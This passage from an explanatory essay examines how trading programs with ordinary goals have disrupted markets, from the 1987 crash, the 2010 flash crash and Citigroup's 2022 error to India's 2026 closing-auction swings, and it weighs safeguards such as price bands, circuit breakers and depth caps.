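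The delays became visible at about 2:42:45 p.m., well over a minute after the plunge began, so they may have deepened it but can't have started it. The late-trade labels appeared at 2:46:18, roughly half a minute after prices had turned upwards, so the labels can't have started the recovery. The researchers suggest instead that a short break in the delayed reports, soon after the E-mini's pause, may have brought traders back.

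### Judging a cause without a second run

The direct test would be to rerun the afternoon of 6 May without the sell algorithm, which is impossible. A faithful simulation isn't possible either, because nobody outside the firms concerned knows what rules the other programs were following. Even Yueshen, who had the seller's own records, wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause was not understood.

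Similar days offer the closest available comparisons. On 9 August 2011, another day of heavy trading and bad news, the E-mini followed much the same path through the afternoon, but without the plunge. There was also no plunge on the days before the crash when order books were lopsided, or on the day of the fund group's earlier sale. These comparisons all support the official account a little, but each relies on very few days, which differed from 6 May in many ways besides the one being tested.

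Aldrich and colleagues suggest that a market near a critical point might collapse after any of the millions of orders sent in a day, much as one more grain can start a slide on a steep pile of sand. The order that set off the crash could then be identified, but identifying it would explain little. I think this goes too far as a defence of the program, which within 20 minutes produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position so far that year.

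The answer also depends on what the program is compared with. If the fund group had sold nothing, the shortage of buyers who would hold their contracts would probably have been much smaller, and the crash at 2:45 p.m. seems unlikely, although a market that weak might have crashed later. The group's own earlier sale suggests that the market would have absorbed the same 75,000 contracts if they had been sold over five hours. It is harder to say whether a price limit would have prevented the crash. The E-mini was still at 1,113 at 2:40 p.m., only 1.3% below its starting price, so a limit of 1,110 would have stopped the program at about the time the plunge began. By then the program had probably sold well over half of the 35,000 contracts it sold during the fall, and the intermediaries who had bought them would still have been trying to resell them.

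## Have other programs with ordinary goals disrupted markets?

Programs with ordinary goals have played a part in market disruptions other than the one on 6 May 2010. For each, it helps to ask what the program was for, what orders it could send, and what amplified the effect of those orders.

### Rules that sell because the price has fallen

Many US pension funds in the 1980s used a hedging method called portfolio insurance. A fund chose a floor for its value and used a formula to move money out of shares as prices fell towards that floor. Suppose a fund has $100 million, wants to keep at least $80 million, and holds shares worth three times the difference, or $60 million. If share prices fall 10%, its shares are worth $54 million and the whole fund $94 million. The formula now allows only 3 × $14 million = $42 million in shares, so the fund must sell $12 million, or 22% of its shares. If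 prices fall another 10%, it must sell another $8.4 million. Real portfolio insurers used more complex formulas from option pricing theory, but these also required selling as prices fell.

The goal was to protect savings, and the orders were ordinary sales of index futures and sometimes shares. Computers calculated the amounts, though people often placed the trades. A single fund could follow such a rule with little effect on others, but by October 1987 funds had insured $60–90 billion of US shares this way, according to the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

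US share prices fell about 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. The Brady report estimated that the insurers' formulas required at least $12 billion of sales in response, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion by Friday's close. That left at least $8 billion of selling for Monday, even if prices fell no further. Other traders could guess this, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

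On Monday 19 October the Dow fell 22.6%. The insurers sold 34,500 index futures contracts, worth about $4 billion, or more than 40% of futures volume excluding market makers' trades. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of just under $21 billion traded on the New York Stock Exchange. One insurer sold $1.1 billion of shares in thirteen batches. According to the Brady report, the insurers still sold only a small fraction of what their formulas called for.

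Portfolio insurance had a more direct feedback than the 2010 program, which responded to volume, and volume needn't rise when the price falls. The insurers responded to the price itself, so any fall they caused required them to sell more. Arbitrage carried their selling from futures into shares, much as it did in 2010. Arbitrage also broke down, because delays at the stock exchange made the trade risky, and futures then fell far below the value of the shares. The Brady report treated shares, futures and options as effectively one market, and argued that the crash was worse because the links between them broke down. Menkveld and Yueshen later made a similar argument about 2010.

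Portfolio insurance probably did not cause the whole fall. *The International Crash of October 1987* (Roll, 1988) compared 23 national stock markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20% that month. The US had one of the smaller declines in local currency, although portfolio insurance was much more common there. The Dow took more than a year to regain its level of the Friday before the crash, whereas the E-mini recovered most of its loss within minutes in 2010. Investors in 1987 seem to have decided that shares were worth less. Portfolio insurance better explains how fast prices fell on 19 October than why they fell.

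A similar kind of hedging contributed to the fall in sterling on 7 October 2016. Shortly after midnight in London, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar in less than a minute, then quickly regained much of the loss. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements investigated and concluded in *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) that the fall resulted from a combination of factors rather than any single one.

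Options hedging was one factor. A bank that has sold options paying out when the pound falls protects itself by selling pounds, and it needs to sell more as the payout becomes likelier. In an invented example, it might need to have sold £45 million in total when the pound is at $1.26 and £60 million at $1.24, so a two-cent fall makes it sell another £15 million. Stop-loss orders added to the selling as the pound fell. People can place both kinds of order without wanting the price to fall, and the bank would much prefer a stable price.

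The time of day made all this worse, because few traders were at work and some of them may have had less experience or less authority to take risks. Then CME Group's exchange paused trading in sterling futures. Some firms relied on the futures price to set their own quotes, so the pause appears to have encouraged them to withdraw from the much larger market in the currency itself. In 2010, by contrast, the recovery followed a pause on the same company's exchange.

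The committee could not establish what started the selling. It found little evidence of a mistyped order but could not rule one out. The sterling episode is therefore good evidence that ordinary hedging rules can amplify a fall, but we cannot infer from it the goal of whatever started the selling.

### A working program with the wrong quantity

Hedging rules can do harm even when the inputs are correct, but the Citigroup incident of 2 May 2022 began with an input error. A trader at the bank's London securities firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value. The resulting basket was worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size. These details come from the final notices that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority published in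 May 2024.

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The trader also saw a pop-up with 711 lines of warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the pop-up without reading the rest. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm designed to sell it in slices over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on several European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after sending it.

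Some European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes during the sale, and Sweden's main index was down about 8% at one point. Fewer people than usual were trading because it was a public holiday in the UK. The FCA said only that the fall coincided with the sale. But the timing was close, and the sale was comparable in size to the $1.9 billion of futures that the 2010 program sold during the E-mini's fall.

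The algorithm worked, and it had the same sort of goal as on any other day, but a benign objective does not protect against a wrong quantity. Splitting the order did reduce the damage. Sending the whole $189 billion at once would have left no time to cancel, but less than 1% of what reached the algorithm had been sold when the trader noticed the error.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, a total of £61.6 million after a 30% discount for settling. The fines were for failures in the firm's controls, above all the lack of a block that would have rejected the whole basket. Neither regulator accused the trader or the firm of trying to move prices.

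By contrast, a malfunction caused the disaster at Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new order-routing software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the change reactivated old code that kept sending child orders without checking whether the parent order was already complete. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

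Any engineer who saw what Knight's router was doing would have called it a bug, and testing the router against its specification could have caught it. The 2010 program would have passed the same kind of test, because it did what its specification required. Citigroup's algorithm would presumably have passed too.

### Swings in India's closing auction

A recent disruption in India shows how hard it can be even to find out which programs were involved. On 3 August 2026 India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), changed how closing prices are set for shares that have futures and options. The closing price had been an average over the last half hour of trading, and a short auction now sets it. One of SEBI's aims was to help index funds match their index, since a fund can trade in the auction at exactly the closing price.

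*SEBI Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of manipulative trades during CAS* (Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India, 2026) includes SEBI's summary of the rules. Ordinary trading in these shares stops at 3:15 p.m., and the exchange calculates a reference price for each. From 3:20, traders can enter orders within 3% of that price. The auction ends at a random moment between 3:28 and 3:30, and the exchange then finds the single price at which the most shares can trade. No shares trade until then, but the exchange publishes an indicative price, the price the auction would produce from the orders entered so far, and an indicative level for the whole index.

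The closing price also affects people who never enter the auction. SEBI (2026) explained in a press release that this price was the basis for settling futures and options on the day they expire. A trader whose index options expired that afternoon could gain or lose money because of share orders that arrived in the last few minutes.

Large swings soon followed on expiry days. The Sensex, an index of 30 large Indian companies, moved by more than 2,000 points within minutes on 27 August, the first monthly expiry under the new system, according to Business Today's *Closing Auction Session* (2026). That is roughly 2.6% of its level earlier in the month. Two IANS reports, *CAS drama* (2026) and *Expiry-day volatility continues as Nifty slips 2.2 pc during CAS* (2026), give figures for two expiry days in September. The Nifty is the main index of India's National Stock Exchange (NSE), and the Bank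 Nifty covers banks. The falls below are from the previous day's close.

| Expiry day | Index | Lowest indicative level | Fall at that level | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Nifty | 22,879 | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 15 September | Bank Nifty | 55,196 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 29 September | Nifty | 22,267 | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 29 September | Bank Nifty | below 53,300 | over 2.1% | 0.4% |

No shares changed hands at the lows of 29 September, although the figures look like a small flash crash. The indicative level was a forecast that proved wrong once later orders arrived. Options traders could still lose money on it, because they could trade until 3:40 and had to decide whether to believe it. The falls on 15 September are harder to interpret, since part of each may have happened before the auction began.

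Trading in the auction was very thin. The Business Standard editorial *Improved closing auction* (2026) put the auction's volume at about 1% of daily share trading, compared with over 12% on the New York Stock Exchange and 10% on Nasdaq. It also reported that daily derivatives turnover, counted by the value of the underlying shares, was more than 200 times share turnover, which makes it about 20,000 times the auction's. This count exaggerates the money at stake, because an option usually costs far less than the shares it refers to. Even so, a trader could move the price cheaply in the auction and profit in the much bigger derivatives market.

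SEBI accused two firms of doing this on 13 August, when Sensex options expired. One was Copthall Mauritius Investment, a unit of JPMorgan Chase. According to SEBI's order, Copthall entered 32 buy orders covering all 30 Sensex shares in the same second, at about 3% above their reference prices. The indicative Sensex jumped by 362 points, or about 0.5%, in two seconds. These orders were worth ₹666 million and made up 99.9% of the value of buy orders in those two seconds. About five and a half minutes later, Copthall entered another ₹981 million of buy orders and cancelled them after seven seconds.

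The other firm, the broker Mansi Share and Stock Broking, entered orders to sell 1.27 million shares in eight companies, many of them well below the reference price, then cancelled nearly all of them. SEBI calculated that the cancellation alone raised the indicative Sensex by 233 points. It found no sign that the two firms had worked together, and said each had pushed the index in the direction that suited its own options. Value Research's *SEBI is fixing the auction. It should fix the right part* reported the regulator's calculation that moving the Sensex's close by 240 points cost about ₹5.7 million in the share market and brought in ₹36.8 million on options.

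If SEBI is right, neither firm had a benign objective, but its findings are preliminary. Business Standard's *JPMorgan India unit to argue that any regulatory breach was technical* (2026) described Copthall's planned defence. Kochuveedan's *Sebi lifts ban on JPMorgan unit, Mansi in CAS manipulation charges* (2026) reported that SEBI had lifted its trading ban on the two firms.

SEBI's view that bidding 3% above the reference price made no economic sense is also open to question. Business Today's *CAS manipulation case Deepak Shenoy questions Sebi's take on high-priced orders* (2026) reported that Shenoy, a fund manager, disputed that extreme prices implied manipulation. In a single-price auction, every buyer pays the same price, so bidding high may be a way to make sure the order trades. An execution algorithm buying all 30 shares for an index fund might send very similar orders, but it would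 be much less likely to cancel ₹981 million of them after seven seconds, or to hold options that paid more if the index rose.

### Algorithms or auction design?

Ashishkumar Chauhan, the head of the NSE, blamed traders' programs for the wider turmoil. He said traders should retrain their algorithms instead of asking SEBI to change the auction (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). His exchange runs one of the auctions, so he had a reason to blame the programs rather than the auction.

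It is unclear which kinds of algorithm he meant. *Improved closing auction* similarly explained that indicative prices fluctuated as algorithmic traders entered and cancelled orders, but this could describe programs filling index funds' orders, hedging options or trying to mislead other traders. Programs may have suffered from the swings as well as caused them, since Outlook Money's *Sebi to review derivative settlement price methodology following CAS rollout* (2026) listed disrupted algorithmic trades among the complaints. Copthall's 32 orders in one second suggest software, but we can't tell from them what kind. The Indian case is therefore not an established example of harm by execution algorithms.

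Others blamed the auction's design. Value Research, which publishes research for fund investors, blamed a gap in the cancellation rules rather than the auction itself. Traders could not cancel market orders after 3:25, but they could enter and cancel limit orders until the end. Value Research noted that the New York Stock Exchange stops cancellations ten minutes before the close. In Press Trust of India's *Experts back Sebi plan to curb expiry-day volatility, manipulation* (2026), the wealth manager Feroze Azeez also faulted the publication of indicative prices and the use of the auction price to settle derivatives. Rajesh Singla, a fund manager, thought the auction was sound in principle but said it had exposed problems in thinly traded shares.

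The evidence favours the design explanation, though it doesn't rule out that the programs contributed. Trading programs run every day, but the reported swings came on expiry days, when the auction price settled derivatives. Newspapers may pay more attention on those days, however. The auction also worked much better when more people used it. On a day when the index company MSCI changed the make-up of its indices, funds had to adjust their holdings, and the auction handled 22% of the day's trading. *Improved closing auction* says the auction had plenty of buyers and sellers on such days. Programs presumably took part then too. Some of the swings may still have required a badly adapted program, but such a program could move the index this far only in a thin auction.

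SEBI has kept the auction, but under a circular of 15 October, from 7 December 2026 expiring derivatives will again settle at a volume-weighted average of trading prices. Expiring index derivatives will stop trading at 3:30, and the auction will run from 3:30 to 3:40. This should partly test the two explanations. If the indicative index still swings by 2% on expiry days when no index option depends on the auction, the settlement link was not the main cause. If the swings stop, the programs could still have contributed, because traders may have retrained them in the meantime, as Chauhan wanted.

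### Thousands of small crashes, and few known causes

Most sudden price moves never lead to an investigation. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied very brief crashes in single US shares. They used Nanex's definition, which requires the price to rise or fall at least ten times without reversing, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They cite earlier research by Johnson and colleagues that found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, or roughly a dozen per trading day across the US stock market. US trading rules have changed since then.

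The rate varied widely with the state of the market. Golub and colleagues counted 2,919 events in October 2008, during the financial crisis (about 127 per trading day), and 491 in May 2010. They found 5,140 events across the four volatile months they studied, with slightly more rises than falls. The average event moved the price by 2.45% in 0.4 seconds and involved about 19 trades and 14,000 shares. Orders worth far less than $4 billion were therefore enough to briefly exhaust one exchange's order book.

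Golub and colleagues attributed 68% of the events to intermarket sweep orders. US rules normally prevent an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. A trader who wants to trade quickly can use a sweep order to keep trading at worse prices on one exchange, provided the trader also sends orders to take the best displayed prices on other exchanges. Because the rules protect only the best price on each exchange, the sweep can bypass many other buyers on those exchanges. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 0.4 seconds and then returned to their earlier price. The fall involved 58 trades totalling 86,000 shares, and 57 of those trades came from sweep orders.

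That looks like one large sale, worth about $10 million, but it is hard to be sure because the data don't identify traders. The data give each trade's time, price, size and exchange, along with codes for special conditions such as a sweep. Several programs sweeping the same book at once would look much like one. Golub and colleagues could not classify 28% of the events. Johnson and colleagues had suggested that many such crashes come from several algorithms interacting, whereas Golub and colleagues mainly blamed the trading rules and the division of trading among exchanges. Public data rarely let anyone trace a small crash to a single order, let alone learn whether the trader was hedging, speculating or making a mistake.

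The famous cases are a biased sample, because regulators investigated the sales of 1987, 2010 and 2022 after prices collapsed. Researchers can use these cases to study how a large order does harm, but not how often. The low average costs in Beason and Wahal's records suggest that execution algorithms handle an enormous number of orders without incident. To estimate the danger of a large, fast order, researchers would also need records of the ones that caused no disruption. Brokers and exchanges hold those records but seldom have a reason to publish them.

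## Which safeguards work when nobody means harm?

Laws against market manipulation would not have stopped the sale of 6 May 2010, because most of them depend on the trader's state of mind. US futures law bans spoofing, but only if the trader intended to cancel the orders. An older ban on manipulating prices requires proof that the trader meant to create an artificial price. In 2011 the CFTC added a rule against manipulation by fraud or deception. It covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, but a fund that offers contracts it wants to sell is not deceiving anyone.

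Two other US rules come closer. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 bans trading with intentional or reckless disregard for orderly execution, but only during the closing period. The program had finished more than an hour before the close. CME Group has applied a similar ban at all hours since 2014. To use it against a seller like this one, CME would have to show that the trader ignored an obvious danger. The trader could reply that a 9% participation rate was less than half the rate Lehalle calls usual.

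European law defines manipulation more broadly, including orders likely to push a price to an abnormal level, whatever the trader intended. But British regulators fined Citigroup over its mistaken sale of 2022 for weak controls rather than for manipulation.

Every large sale moves the price, so a law that punished price impact alone would punish pension funds for selling shares. Protection against disruption by honest sellers has to come from limits on the orders themselves.

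### Limits inside the program

A price limit, or a cap on the size of each sell order relative to the buy orders waiting, makes a program sell less as a crash develops. These limits are very easy to build, but they protect the market only if the user switches them on, and the seller on 6 May had set no price limit.

Excluding the program's own trades from the volume it measured would have helped little, because it would still have counted everyone else's. In the simple model of the feedback loop, this change would have reduced the pace at which the program settled by about 14% if each contract was re-traded 3.9 times, and by 9% if there was no re-trading.

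A human check looks more promising. On an ordinary afternoon, the 9% rule would have sold about 420 contracts a minute, compared with about 2,600 during the fall. If it had been set to pause until a person confirmed whenever it sold at more than three times its expected pace, it would probably have stopped within the first few minutes, well before the plunge. The check would not have triggered on a normal day.

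The weak point of a confirmation prompt is that the person answering it can dismiss it. Citigroup's trader dismissed the pop-up warnings, and somebody hedging because the market is falling has a strong reason to click "continue". The check would be safer if the program slowed to its expected pace until somebody approved a faster one.

### Checks at the broker

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 and effective the following year, requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer over a pre-set credit or capital limit, and to block erroneous orders (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). SEC staff guidance explains that blocking erroneous orders means checking the price and size of each order individually.

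An execution algorithm largely defeats the size check, because each child order can pass even when the parent order would fail. The credit check covers the total, but it protects the broker against a customer who can't pay, and a manager with a $75 billion portfolio could pay for a $4.1 billion hedge.

Requiring firms to have controls doesn't guarantee that the controls work, either. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router ran out of control in August 2012, and the firm later paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule, according to Mondaq.

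FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticised firms on its *Market Access Rule* page for 2024, and again in 2026, for setting price and size limits without considering how much liquidity was available or how long it took to replenish. That failing is closer to the 2010 problem. A broker that heeded this criticism would tighten its limits when the order book thinned, but limits on single orders would still miss a long series of small ones.

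The market access rule covers only trading in securities, as Mondaq notes, so it does not apply to the E-mini, which is a futures contract. Since 2012 the CFTC has required the firms that clear futures trades to screen customers' orders against limits based on factors such as position size and order size. It also proposed detailed rules for automated trading but withdrew them in 2020. Instead, it told exchanges to adopt their own rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading.

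The European Union requires more of brokers and trading firms. Its MiFID II rules, in force since 2018, require brokers that give clients direct electronic access to an exchange to have controls against trading that could "contribute to a disorderly market", in the words of Markets Media. That duty covers harm to others as well as the broker's own losses. Before using an algorithm, firms must also test whether it could contribute to disorderly trading, and they must keep a kill switch that can cancel all its waiting orders at once. The UK kept these duties when it left the EU.

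Testing might catch a program like the one used in 2010, but not if the test only replays past trading, which would not reveal the feedback loop. A kill switch depends on somebody deciding to press it. Citigroup's trader took about 15 minutes to cancel an order that was thousands of times too large. The E-mini's whole fall in 2010 lasted 13 minutes, and the order was the intended size, so there was no such error to notice.

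### Price bands and pauses for single shares

Exchanges can act without knowing who is selling or why. The main US safeguard for single shares is a system of price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which the SEC approved in 2012 and exchanges began to introduce in April 2013. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the system blocks trades more than a set percentage away from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $25 and the band is 5%, the share can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. When the lowest offer falls to the bottom of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

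The table gives the main US thresholds as of early December 2026, including those for the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all shares together.

| Safeguard | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Band for large companies and active funds, above $3 | 5% from the five-minute average (10% in the last 25 minutes of the day) | No trades outside the band; five-minute pause after 15 seconds at the limit |
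| Band for most other shares above $3 | 10% | The same |
| Overnight band, due to start on 6 December 2026 | Generally 20% from the closing or early-evening price | No trades outside the band; no automatic pause |
| Market-wide breaker, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide breaker, level 2 | Down 13%, before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt |
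| Market-wide breaker, level 3 | Down 20% at any time | Trading ends for the day |

The SEC approved the overnight bands in August in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) because some exchanges plan to trade 23 hours a day. Few people trade at night, so a modest order can move prices a long way.

In 2025 shares reached the edge of their price band 97,195 times, but only 11% of these episodes led to a trading pause. In the rest, traders filled or cancelled the order at the limit within 15 seconds. There were 10,763 pauses, or about 43 a day, up 22% on 2024. Nearly two-thirds were in the shares of smaller companies. The thousand or so largest companies together averaged less than one pause a day, so the bands rarely interfere with ordinary trading in big shares.

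These bands rule out the strangest prices of 2010. A share with an average price near $40 can't trade at one cent, however few buyers remain. Exchanges also banned stub quotes, and a registered market maker in a large company's shares must now keep its prices within 8% of the best available for most of the day.

The bands do much less against a steady decline, because they move with the average. A share that loses 1% a minute stays only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose a third of its value in 40 minutes without triggering a pause.

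Researchers disagree about whether the pauses calm trading. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, compared pauses in Nasdaq shares with similar price moves from before the rules took effect. Traders used the pauses to work out a better price, but afterwards prices swung more and liquidity was worse. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found that pauses in Tokyo reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices.

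The Tokyo study has the cleverer design. Shares that pause are already in trouble, so comparing them with shares that don't pause is misleading. Tokyo sets its thresholds in yen, not percentages. If the threshold is ¥30, for example, a ¥1,000 share pauses after a 3% move and a ¥1,500 share after only 2%. A share's price level has little to do with how troubled it is, so Kasahara and Yamada could separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the trouble. They also found that the pauses helped because traders used the time to send well-priced orders in the opposite direction.

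Their result is harder to apply to a flash crash. Most Tokyo pauses happen at the morning open, not during an afternoon decline, and exchanges there lift a pause as soon as enough opposing orders arrive. The benefit was also weaker for volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling.

Europe leaves more of the design to each exchange. London and the other major European exchanges pause trading in a share for a fixed time and reopen it with an auction. The *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, proposes common standards for setting the thresholds that trigger these pauses. ESMA sent the standards to the European Commission for approval that April. The draft would require exchanges to consider an instrument's liquidity, price level and volatility, according to The Trade's *ESMA firms up rules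 of engagement amid market turbulence*.

### When the pauses got in the way

On Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia, US shares opened sharply lower and price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of about three each. When a fund had to be paused repeatedly in one morning, the earlier pauses had not settled its price.

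The price of an exchange-traded fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns because arbitrageurs buy the fund when it is too cheap and sell those shares. That morning both halves of the trade became difficult. According to the SEC staff's research note, reprinted in part in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 a.m. Other venues were trading those shares, but arbitrageurs had less reliable prices for valuing a fund. Once trading in the fund paused, they couldn't buy it.

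Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, examined what the paused funds had in common. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds whose order books thinned most were five times as likely as those whose order books thinned least. The funds that usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved least closely with it. Investors who want to leave the stock market quickly tend to sell the funds that track it closely.

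The pauses can't have caused the first falls. The bands were twice as wide as normal in the opening 15 minutes, so even a large fund had to move 10% before trading in it paused, and most of the paused funds in Gerig and Murphy's sample first paused in that period. But the pauses could slow the recovery by keeping buyers out. Exchanges also had no common procedure for restarting trading in a share after a pause, and ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that this may have added to the volatility.

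The market-wide breaker didn't trigger either, although SPY fell 7.8%, more than the breaker's 7% threshold. The breaker depends on the official S&P 500 index, which still used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened on the New York exchange. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%.

Exchanges have since fixed part of this. In 2020 they stopped doubling the price bands at the open, and under their current rules other exchanges generally wait for a share's main exchange to reopen it. Several also extend a reopening auction if the price is still too far from the last price. The exchanges' own *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that in March 2020, funds on exchanges with such extensions were less likely to pause again soon after a market-wide halt. The comparison is only suggestive, because different exchanges list different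 funds.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

If investors know that trading will stop when the market is down 7%, those who fear being stuck may sell at 6%, and their selling makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. A safeguard with a strong magnet effect could cause the disruption it is meant to prevent.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled a market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors in the model dislike holding shares they can't sell, so prices have to fall further to attract buyers as the halt approaches. Chen and his co-authors then checked the predictions against E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. They found larger price swings and heavier trading as the market neared the threshold, and the swings grew faster the closer it came, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit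 breakers*. But bad news also produces large swings and heavy trading, so the pattern doesn't prove that the breaker was responsible.

Whatever its cause, the heavier trading would make a percentage-of-volume program sell faster as the halt approached.

Other studies of March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 set off four market-wide halts in ten days, found no magnet effect. The MWCB Working Group pointed out that the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and that on the halt days it kept falling after trading resumed. This is weak evidence, because price moves after a halt reveal little about whether people hurried to sell before it. Research by WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, provides more direct evidence. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. However, both groups represent exchanges, which run the circuit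 breakers, and four halts in one month are a very small sample.

It is also unclear how much those halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they had calmed trading, but it had no similar days without halts to compare them with. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile right after trading reopened, though investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached the threshold and would probably have been fine without the halts.

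A badly chosen threshold can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with a first threshold of only 5% in a volatile market. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts delayed the discovery of fair prices and increased volatility.

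### What would have held back the 2010 order?

The market-wide circuit breaker gave no protection on 6 May 2010. It required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell only about 9%, and its rules allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the selling program started.

Today's circuit breaker would probably have been triggered. The E-mini had settled the day before at about 1,164, so a 7% fall would have taken it to about 1,083, and it fell to 1,056. But in March 2020, CME Group staff stopped the futures by hand about a minute after the breaker had halted shares. With a similar delay on 6 May, the E-mini might well have reached the same low before anybody stopped it. The breaker would also have closed the whole US stock market for 15 minutes, even though a five-second pause in one contract was followed by a recovery that day.

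Price bands would have blocked most of the absurd share prices but probably not the fall in the index. The E-mini lost about 5% in the five and a half minutes before its low, so a fund that closely tracked it would have been less than 5% below its own five-minute average. The order would have passed the broker's checks unless the broker had limited the total sold per minute.

A strict depth cap could have done much more. At 2:30 p.m. the waiting buy orders totaled about 47,000 contracts. A cap of 5% of that per minute would have allowed about 2,350 contracts, close to what the program was selling anyway, so it would have made little difference until the order book collapsed. A cap of 1% would have allowed about 470 a minute, so the program could have sold at most about 6,300 contracts by the time of the low, instead of 35,000.

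On a day with ordinary volume and as many waiting buyers as that morning, the 1% cap would have allowed about 1,000 contracts a minute. The 9% rule would have needed only about 420, so the cap would not have slowed the fund's selling. On 6 May, the cap would have left the fund with little more than half its hedge in place when the stock market closed at 4 p.m., even if the order book had become no thinner. The incomplete hedge would have turned out well because prices recovered. If the Greek crisis had instead brought a lasting fall, the fund's investors would have lost more money because the cap, in protecting the market, had delayed the hedge.

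## Did the harm come from the goal, the orders or the market's connections?

A depth cap limits the orders a program can send, but it also changes the user's instruction from "sell 75,000 contracts" to "sell 75,000 contracts if there are enough buyers". Much of the disagreement about what went wrong on 6 May 2010 depends on whether people count such limits as part of the program's goal.

Those who use the flash crash as a warning about automated systems usually have an argument like this in mind:

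1. The program's goal was benign. It was to complete a hedge, with no aim to harm or deceive anyone or to profit from moving the price.
2. The program did what its user told it to do.
3. Its selling contributed to serious harm.
4. So a benign goal does not guarantee safe effects, even when the system works correctly.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because one counterexample refutes a guarantee. The conclusion doesn't imply that such harm is common or that goals don't matter. Premise 3 requires only that the sale made the crash likelier or worse, so most of the disputes about causation don't undermine the argument.

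Premise 2 has wide support. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011) attributes the crash to interactions between independently managed systems, not to software bugs. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses it as an example of a system failure in which each algorithm worked as intended. But "as intended" could refer to the program's instruction or to the fund's purpose. The program at least roughly followed its instruction, but the fund intended to protect its investors, and selling at 6% below the starting price did that badly. Premise 1 is about the fund's purpose, and premise 2 is about the program's instruction. "Goal" can mean either, and the main objection to the argument relies on this ambiguity.

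### Changing one thing at a time

Nobody can rerun 6 May with only the goal, the orders or the market changed to see whether the crash would still happen, but a few comparisons come close.

The same firm had earlier made a sale at least as large using a different method, which took more than five hours and caused no comparable crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that speed would matter because traders treat very fast selling as a sign that terrible news is coming. In a model they developed with Wang, the price collapses as soon as traders notice such selling, then rebounds when no news arrives, even if the heavy selling continues. That could explain why the price was rising when the program sold fastest.

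The numbers fit less well. In the model, the temporary fall is proportional to the speed of selling. Kyle and Obizhaeva predict a fall of 0.61% at a normal pace. They estimate that the program sold about 15 times as fast as earlier sales of similar size, which would make the fall about 9%. By their measure, the actual fall was 5.12%. The timing doesn't fit either, because traders in the model react at once, but the E-mini lost less than 15 points in the first eight minutes. Under other assumptions about volatility and the links between markets, their formula predicts a fall of 0.76% to 2.91% at a normal pace, so speed would account for less of the actual fall.

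The two sales differed in more than speed. The firm used other algorithms for the earlier sale, and the market may have been deeper on that day. The speed on 6 May also came partly from the market's heavy volume. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the orders from the effect of market conditions.

We would expect the same rule to have little effect in a deep market. The nearest evidence is the rebound, when there were more buyers and prices rose even though the program was selling fast. But the crash had helped bring in those buyers by lowering the price, so the rebound can't show that a deeper market would have prevented the crash.

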